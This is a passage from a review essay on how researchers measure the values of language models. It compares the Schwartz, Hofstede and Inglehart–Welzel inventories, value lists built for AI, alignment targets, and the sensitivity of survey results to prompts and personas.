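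Five language models did the conversion. Each assigned every question to one or more of Schwartz's values, and a majority vote decided the final assignments. A person's score for a value is the average of their answers to the questions assigned to it, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about how important friends are in the respondent's life. All five models assigned it to stimulation and conformity, which Zhang and colleagues treat as a sign of high confidence. But by Schwartz's definitions, the obvious choice is benevolence, the welfare of people one is close to. Stimulation and conformity are also at opposite poles of one of his axes. A respondent who calls friends very important gets the full score of 1 towards both values, and one who calls them not at all important gets 0. The conversion therefore moves the two scores in the same direction,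 when under Schwartz's theory they should move in opposite directions.

The five models probably learned from much of the same text, so they can make the same mistake. Their agreement shows that the labels are repeatable, but not that they are correct.

The human results give another reason for doubt. In the converted data, universalism, power and conformity rank highest worldwide, although power came last in surveys using Schwartz's own questionnaires. This difference is more likely to come from the questions than from a real rise in how much people value power, since each value is scored from a different set of questions and some are easier to agree with than others. The scores may still be useful for comparing respondents on one value, but they are a poor basis for ranking the values.

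Researchers could test the conversion without collecting new data, because respondents in the 2005–2008 wave also rated the ten Schwartz portraits. If the conversion works, converted scores for power should correlate more strongly with ratings of the power portrait than with ratings of the other nine. Without such a test, researchers can't apply the cross-cultural support for Schwartz's questionnaires to the converted scores, because those scores come from answers to other questions.

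### Lists made for AI

Some researchers have concluded that no list made for people is enough. Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and organized the values in them with an extended version of Schwartz's list that has 12 types of value instead of ten. They report that alignment researchers often overlook values such as loyalty and environmental protection. These omissions would have been hard to notice if they had collected values only from AI papers instead of starting from Schwartz.

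Shen also led a related study that, according to Ye and colleagues, found the SVS and the PVQ insufficient for AI and added 11 statements based on the alignment literature. Such additions can cover things that matter in a machine but that psychologists would not ask a person about, such as whether it can explain its decisions. However, they lack the evidence behind the original values, because nobody knows which values a new one is close to or opposite on the circle until someone tests it as Schwartz tested his.

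In *Value Imprint*, Obi, Pant and colleagues (2024) instead made a list for labelling preference data, in which people or models have marked the better of two answers. They searched nine journals in philosophy, ethics and technology studies for the phrase "human value", gave each paper a value based on its main theme, and grouped the values into seven categories. Five researchers then labelled 6,501 texts from a preference dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. When all five labelled the same 200 texts, their agreement was high (0.85 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect). The last column of the table, which is not from Obi and colleagues, gives the closest match by Schwartz's definitions.

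| Category | Share of texts | Closest Schwartz value |
|---|---|---|
| Information seeking | 37.0% | None |
| Wisdom and knowledge | 30.8% | Self-direction (thought), loosely |
| Duty and accountability | 9.5% | Benevolence (dependability) or conformity |
| Civility and tolerance | 7.6% | Universalism (tolerance) |
| Empathy and helpfulness | 6.1% | Benevolence (caring) |
| Well-being and peace | 5.9% | Security |
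| Justice and human and animal rights | 3.1% | Universalism (concern) |

About two thirds of the texts fall into the first two categories, which have no good match in Schwartz. People use chatbots largely to find things out, so a list of life goals would leave most of this dataset unlabelled or force it into categories that don't fit. But none of the seven categories is about power, pleasure or tradition, so someone checking whether the data rewards dominance would need another list.

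Each text also gets only one label, which hides conflicts between values. If a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret, a single label can record either information or the partner's rights, but not how the answer balances the two.

Obi and colleagues trained a small language model on their labels and used it to label three complete datasets. They checked 500 of its labels by hand and found that 84 percent were correct. But they included both the chosen and the rejected answers from Anthropic's data, and a model learns from the difference between the two. If 40 percent of the chosen answers and 40 percent of the rejected ones are about information, training on them does not reward information. The published shares therefore describe what the conversations are about. To find out which values a model would learn from the data, a researcher would have to compare the labels of the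 chosen answers with those of the rejected ones.

Other researchers derive their lists from what models produce. In *Values in the Wild* (2025), Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic used a language model to extract 3,307 values from hundreds of thousands of real conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many kinds of conversation, while others were specific to a subject, such as healthy boundaries in relationship advice and historical accuracy in answers about controversial events. No general questionnaire for people would have asked about these, and the values come from real use of the model. But the list depends on one company's models and on what its users asked, so it might omit values that matter only in rare emergencies.

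Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2025) based their generative psycho-lexical approach on an old idea in personality research, that qualities important to people end up as words in their language. They collected value words from text written by language models and measured these values in hundreds of simulated participants (language models instructed to play different people). They then used factor analysis to group the values into five factors, including social responsibility and rule-following.

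Ye and colleagues report that this system outperforms Schwartz's, for example in predicting how safe a model is. The review and the new system share a first author, so independent tests would be welcome. The review notes that a similar project by Biedma and colleagues arrived at a different structure, and that such lists may depend on the models and tools used to make them. By contrast, researchers have found Schwartz's circle in many countries using different questionnaires.

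Another drawback of a list based on model output is that it can't show whether a model's priorities resemble those of its users, which is often why researchers measured them. That comparison needs a list that works for both models and people. A list made only for models is best suited to comparing them with each other and predicting their behaviour.

### From what people value to what a machine should do

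Schwartz included power and hedonism because people pursue them, not because he thought they should. This makes his list suitable for measuring what people value, but less suitable as a target for AI, because it does not show what a machine ought to promote. For example, developers who gave an AI system the average person's interest in power would reproduce the data accurately but make the system more dangerous.

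In their steering experiments, Zhang and colleagues demonstrated control by raising power and tradition and lowering stimulation and universalism in two small models. They could have done the reverse with the same method, and the ten scores don't show which change would be an improvement.

A target also has to specify whether the model should have the value itself or serve it in others. A model can help someone plan an enjoyable holiday without seeking pleasure itself, and it may best protect a user's independence by showing little of its own. Schwartz's questionnaires don't need this distinction because respondents rate the guiding principles of their own lives.

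Many alignment researchers justify a focus on values by citing the philosopher Iason Gabriel. His *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) compares six possible goals for an AI system and considers values the best. Shen and colleagues summarize his objections to the other five. People's instructions don't cover everything they care about, and their intentions may be harmful. The preferences their behaviour reveals may be for things that hurt them, or may reflect being used to having little. If an AI system instead followed the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, researchers would have to correct the preferences they observe. Finally, something can be in a person's interest without that person being entitled to it, as with the proceeds of theft.

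Gabriel, however, uses "values" to mean moral principles about what one ought to do, while Schwartz uses it to mean desirable goals, including a person's desire for control over others. In Gabriel's scheme, a high score for power would be closer to a preference. Shen and colleagues adopt Gabriel's goal but organize human values with an extension of Schwartz's list, so they use the word in two different senses. Gabriel's argument supports aligning AI with values in his sense, but it does not justify using a psychological inventory as the target.

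Kim and colleagues partly fill the gap by adding other lists to Schwartz's, including a catalogue of human rights and the philosopher W. D. Ross's seven duties, such as keeping promises and not harming others. Duties and rights can limit what one may do in pursuit of a value, but ValueFlow treats them as further qualities to strengthen or weaken. People who believe in a right to a fair trial do not usually think of it as adjustable in this way. Kim and colleagues state that they do not mean to prescribe any single value system, which is consistent with using the lists to describe and steer.

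Matching each model to its own user, as in EVALUESTEER, avoids choosing one set of values for everyone. The objection still applies to a user who wants help dominating other people.

The best reply to the objection is that developers can't choose a target fairly without knowing what people value. Gabriel himself doubts that anyone can settle which moral theory is true in a way that everybody accepts. He proposes looking for principles that people can endorse despite their disagreements, and discusses three ways to find them. Each needs a different kind of record:

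- Overlapping consensus: people with different moral outlooks look for principles that all of them can accept, such as human rights. They need to know which outlooks exist and where these overlap.
- Veil of ignorance: people choose principles without knowing their own position in society. They need the least data, but should know the range of values they might turn out to hold.
- Social choice: a voting rule or similar procedure combines everyone's views. It needs the views of individuals, not national averages.

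Value inventories provide part of this. The high rank of benevolence in almost every country is a promising start for an overlapping consensus, and individual answers to the PVQ would be more useful for social choice than Inglehart's or Hofstede's country scores. But people's priorities for their own lives are not necessarily what they want from an AI assistant. Someone who lives by tradition may not want the assistant to urge tradition on others, and someone who enjoys risk may want a cautious assistant.

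Researchers can also ask people directly which values matter in a particular situation. Kim and colleagues describe one such method, Moral Graph Elicitation (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024), in which a language model helps to interview people and the researchers then reconcile the answers into a target that the participants endorse. This produces a target more directly than any inventory could, but an inventory would still help to check whether the participants' values resemble those of the population they are supposed to represent.

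## Does the choice of inventory change what is found about an AI system?

Researchers using different frameworks have reached different conclusions about AI models. On the Inglehart–Welzel map, American and Chinese models both fall on the self-expression side. *Understanding Cultural Alignment in Multilingual LLMs via Natural Debate Statements* (Negru, Lemnaru and colleagues, 2026) used Hofstede's six dimensions and found that the American and Chinese models it tested differed in roughly the same ways as the people of the two countries. *An Evaluation of Cultural Value Alignment in LLM* (2025), which also used six cultural dimensions, found that the models' profiles for all countries were close together, near the middle of almost every dimension.

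These studies also used different models, prompts and scoring methods, so the inventory may not be the cause of their different results. Negru and colleagues asked four models whether they agreed with statements from an online debate site, such as the claim that unpaid internships should be banned. They compared the two countries' models only on statements where the two groups had disagreed, which exaggerates the difference. The same four models also decided which dimension each statement measured, although human checkers confirmed about 95 percent of a sample of those decisions.

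A fair test would apply several inventories to the same models under the same conditions, but such studies are very rare. Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) gave the same models Schwartz's and Hofstede's questionnaires in *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*. Nobody seems to have done this with all three inventories, though a few other researchers have combined frameworks more loosely.

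### Several frameworks, the same models

Borah, Jin and Mihalcea (2025), in *The Curious Case of Curiosity across Human Cultures and LLMs*, compared questions that people in 18 countries had posted on Yahoo! Answers with questions that language models wrote when told to come from those countries. They counted words associated with several cultural theories, including that of Edward Hall, who distinguished cultures that communicate indirectly from those that spell things out. They then judged whether the differences between countries matched what each theory predicts:

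| Dimension | People | Llama 3 8B | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individualism (Hofstede) | Mixed | Match | No match | Mixed |
| Uncertainty avoidance (Hofstede) | Mixed | No match | No match | Mixed |
| Indulgence (Hofstede) | Match | Match | No match | Mixed |
| Long-term orientation (Hofstede) | Mixed | Mixed | No match | Mixed |
| Openness vs conservation (Schwartz) | Match | Match | Mixed | Mixed |
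| Indirect vs direct communication (Hall) | No match | No match | No match | No match |

Llama matches Schwartz's prediction but not Hall's, so the choice of framework clearly affects what is found about it. Llama's results differ just as much among Hofstede's own dimensions, so the choice of dimension can matter as much as the framework.

The table is also a poor guide to how well a model represents people, because the people themselves matched only two of the six predictions. On individualism, Llama followed the textbook pattern more closely than the people did. And word counts are only a rough substitute for answers to a value questionnaire.

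Greco, La Cava and Tagarelli (2026), in *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models*, took ten traits from the World Values Survey, such as religiosity and trust, and had a language model write a persona for each of the 93,312 possible combinations. The model then answered three sets of questions as each persona:

- The ten questions behind the Inglehart–Welzel map. The personas spread over a much wider area than real countries do.
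- 36 other questions from the World Values Survey. The answers broadly resembled those of people from the same continent with similar education and a similar place of residence.
- The 36 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures six moral concerns. Loyalty, authority and purity varied clearly with the persona's traits, but care, equality and proportionality varied much less.

A researcher who measured only care and equality might conclude that a persona's culture hardly matters, while the map suggests that it matters a great deal. However, the map result was almost guaranteed, because if a persona's description says that she is very happy and trusts most people, the model is likely to report happiness and trust when answering as her. The moral questionnaire is a better test because most of its items don't simply repeat the description.

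Greco and colleagues repeated the work with two other models and found similar broad patterns, but the traits most closely linked to each moral concern differed from model to model.

### Placing a model on the map

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, describe the usual way to place a model on the Inglehart–Welzel map, which follows a 2024 study by Tao and colleagues:

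1. The researchers rebuild the map's two axes from the countries' averages on the ten indicators, using principal component analysis.
2. A model answers the same ten questions. The prompt tells it to respond as a human being and to give only a number or category. The researchers repeat this with different wordings of the prompt.
3. They weight the model's answers in the same way as the countries' averages and rescale the results to fit the published map.

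The rescaling formulas are

*x* = 1.81 × first component + 0.38

*y* = 1.61 × second component − 0.01,

where a higher *x* means more self-expression and a higher *y* means more secular-rational values. A model that scores 1.5 on the first component and 0.5 on the second would be at about (3.1, 0.8).

A country's position is an average over many people who disagree, so it is rarely extreme, whereas a model can give the same extreme answer every time. Four of the models that Nguyen and Ahmad tested always rated the justifiability of homosexuality 10 out of 10. A model's position can therefore be where there are no countries, and the nearest country may not be very similar.

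The map also leaves out more about individuals than about countries. When Greco and colleagues ran the analysis on individuals' answers, two components accounted for only 39 percent of the variation, compared with more than 70 percent for national averages.

### Does the model stay in place?

Nguyen and Ahmad tested 12 models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and nine small open models. They wrote 30 versions of the prompt by combining three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) with ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "an average human being". They also ran one version ten times to measure random variation.

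For each model and question, they calculated a noise-to-signal ratio:

ratio = (spread across repeated runs + spread across prompts) / spread between models

The ratio compares the spread of one model's answers with the spread between models, both measured as standard deviations. When it is above 1, the noise in one model's answers is larger than the typical difference between models. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of the 117 combinations of model and question that could be scored (42 percent), and exceeded 2 for 14 of them.

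Changing only the tone of the prompt moved Mistral 7B 2.4 units on the map, about the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5-3B only 0.1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave a different answer about homosexuality in 25 of the 29 other versions of the prompt. Larger models were not always steadier, since GPT-4o was much noisier than GPT-4o-mini.

Two models could not be placed on the map because they refused to answer some of the questions. Llama 3.1 8B refused those on homosexuality and abortion, and AceGPT, a model designed for Arabic speakers, refused the one on national pride. Countries differ a lot on these questions, so leaving them out would change what the map measures.

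The 42 percent figure depends partly on how Nguyen and Ahmad combined the two kinds of noise. Suppose a model's answers have a spread of 0.8 across runs and 1.2 across prompts, while the spread between models is 1.6. Adding the first two gives 2.0, which is 1.25 times the spread between models, so the model fails the test. If the two sources are independent, the usual method is to take the square root of the sum of their squares. That lowers the ratio to 0.90, and the model passes.

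The "signal" in the ratio is also the difference between models, not between countries. If all the models gave nearly the same answer, the signal would be small and the ratio could be high, even if that answer was far from the average in most countries. The test is therefore good evidence against ranking models by small differences in position, but weaker evidence against broad statements about where they are on the map. With a neutral prompt, all ten models that could be placed, including four Chinese ones, were in the self-expression half of the map. Every prompt was in English, so the Chinese models might have answered differently in Chinese.

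Even a small change to a question's wording can affect the result. When Nguyen and Ahmad replaced the survey's question about how important God is with one about "the role of God", the median ratio for that item was 1.45. It fell to 0.95 when they restored the original wording.

*Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) had already tested three assumptions behind such surveys: that a model's answers are stable, that its fit with a culture on some issues predicts its fit on others, and that prompts can reliably make it represent a particular culture. According to Nguyen and Ahmad, five leading models failed all three tests. The second failure matters most for the choice of inventory. If a model's agreement with Japanese people about family does little to predict its agreement with them about politics, researchers can't assume that a result from one inventory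 would hold for another.

### The same questions with different instructions

Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, kept the questions fixed and changed the task. Four models answered 101 World Values Survey questions in seven languages. In the first condition, the only clue to a country was the language of the question. In the others, they told the model that the user came from a certain country, told it to answer as a person from there, or asked it to predict what such a person would say.

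The table shows how much closer each model's answers came to those of real respondents, compared with its answers in English without any mention of a country. The gap for those English answers was between about 0.31 and 0.37 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Language only | User's country | Persona | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
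| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Asking GPT-5.4 for a prediction closed about a fifth of the gap, more than twice as much as asking it to play a person from the country. For Claude, the two instructions made no difference to the average. Gains were largest on subjects such as religion and gender roles, but models still did poorly on trust in institutions and democracy. An inventory with many questions about religion could therefore make a model look better at representing other cultures than an inventory about politics would.

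The instructions also change what researchers measure. If a model correctly predicts how Egyptians answer, it has some information about Egypt, but it may not share Egyptian values or act on them when advising an Egyptian user.

### Nationality or social position?

In Europe, the choice of questions changed which personal characteristics best explained how closely people agreed with a model. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared ten models with 50,116 people from 29 European countries and Israel who answered the European Social Survey of 2023–24. They asked each model every question 20 times and kept its most common answer. They scored how close each respondent's answers were to the model's, from 0 to 1.

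The full set of questions covered Schwartz's values and subjects such as gay rights, climate change and trust. On this set, a respondent's country alone explained between 7 and 28 percent of the variation in fit, depending on the model. That was about as much as, or more than, 15 social traits, including education, income and religion, explained together.

When Wightman and colleagues used only the 21 Schwartz portraits, country explained much less for the GPT, DeepSeek and Mistral Medium models, both in absolute terms and relative to the social traits. Claude Opus 4.6 was the only model for which country still explained much more than the traits. The respondents, the models and the way of asking were the same in both analyses, so the difference must come from the questions.

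This matches the research on people, in which nationality predicts opinions on sexuality and religion better than it predicts basic priorities. A researcher who wants a model to fit everyone's values equally well might therefore focus on countries after using the broad set, but on social groups after using Schwartz's portraits.

On the full set, the models agreed more with richer, better-educated and less religious people. The gaps between countries hardly shrank when Wightman and colleagues reweighted each country to have the same mix of social traits, so differences in social make-up did not explain them. The average gap between Sweden, the best-fitting country, and Bulgaria, the worst-fitting, was 0.09. The largest gap within any social trait was 0.05, between Protestants and Muslims. Questions on gay rights and gender equality may account for part of the religious gap.

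The overall scores are a poor way to rank the models, because a model can score well by choosing middle answers. If three people answer 2, 5 and 8 on a scale from 0 to 10, a model that answers 5 gets an average score of 0.82, and one that answers 8 gets 0.73. Claude Opus 4.7, which had the highest overall score, often chose the midpoint.

### From questionnaires to situations

Yao and colleagues tested whether a questionnaire can show which values people would put first in a concrete situation. For their dataset, Re³Culture, they recruited more than 700 people (924 in their tables) from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Participants completed the 21-item PVQ and Hofstede's VSM 2013. They also judged situations they considered realistic and important in their culture, such as whether to accept a classmate's exam notes if you might be unable to return the favour. For each situation,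 they ranked the values that should guide the answer, then wrote their answer. The dataset contains 6,402 of these judgments.

To compare the rankings with the PVQ, Yao and colleagues had a language model assign each chosen value to one of Schwartz's ten. They then took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a situation and checked whether the participant's PVQ scores put them in the same order. The orders matched for about 53 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

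The order of priorities also changed with the subject, so a single profile cannot show it fully. In questions about law and social justice, participants on average gave conformity more weight than self-direction (0.20 against 0.15, as shares of all the values they chose). In questions about personal life choices, they gave self-direction three times the weight of conformity (0.36 against 0.12).

The result is a serious warning against using PVQ scores to decide what a model should say in a particular case. It does not show that the questionnaire fails to measure values, for several reasons:

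- The short PVQ has only two or three items per value, so its scores are imprecise.
- Participants mostly chose from a list of up to 12 values prepared for each question, so the situation partly determined what they could rank.
- The language model had to assign each chosen value to a single Schwartz value, even when it fitted several.
- Schwartz's theory concerns people's general priorities, which may predict what they do over many situations better than what they do in one. If each comparison had an independent 53 percent chance of being right, a majority of 101 comparisons would agree with the questionnaire about 73 percent of the time.

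Yao and colleagues reported no equivalent test for Hofstede's questionnaire, so their data can't show which of the two questionnaires better predicts priorities in concrete situations. They did compare models with people on both, and found each time that models playing members of a community represented it less well than a random subset of its real members. Telling the major commercial models to play members of a culture improved their fit on both questionnaires, but did not consistently improve it in concrete situations. A better questionnaire score alone therefore doesn't show that a model's answers will suit the culture.

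### Inventory, prompt or situation?

These studies can't show which of the three matters most, because none varied all three and they measured effects on different scales. A shift of 2.4 map units is not comparable with a prediction that is right 53 percent of the time.

The evidence of an effect on results is strongest for the prompt. Nguyen and Ahmad changed the prompt while keeping the questions and models the same, as did Wedgwood and colleagues, and the results often changed substantially. So if two inventories give different results for a model, researchers should first check whether the prompts were the same.

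The effect of the inventory depends on the research question. The choice of inventory changed the relative importance of nationality and social traits in Europe, but it did not change Yao and colleagues' conclusion that models are poor substitutes for people. In their study, switching from questionnaires to situations made more difference than switching from Schwartz to Hofstede. This is one study of four Asian communities, but its comparison is the most relevant for anyone who cares about the advice a model gives, because users rarely ask a model to fill in a questionnaire.

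A study that separates the three effects would be much easier to run on models than on people, because models don't get tired. The PVQ-RR, the VSM's value questions and Inglehart's ten indicators have 91 items in total. Asking each item ten times under each of 30 prompts would take 27,300 short answers per model. Researchers could then give the same models a set of concrete situations and see which inventory, under which prompt, best predicts what the models do.
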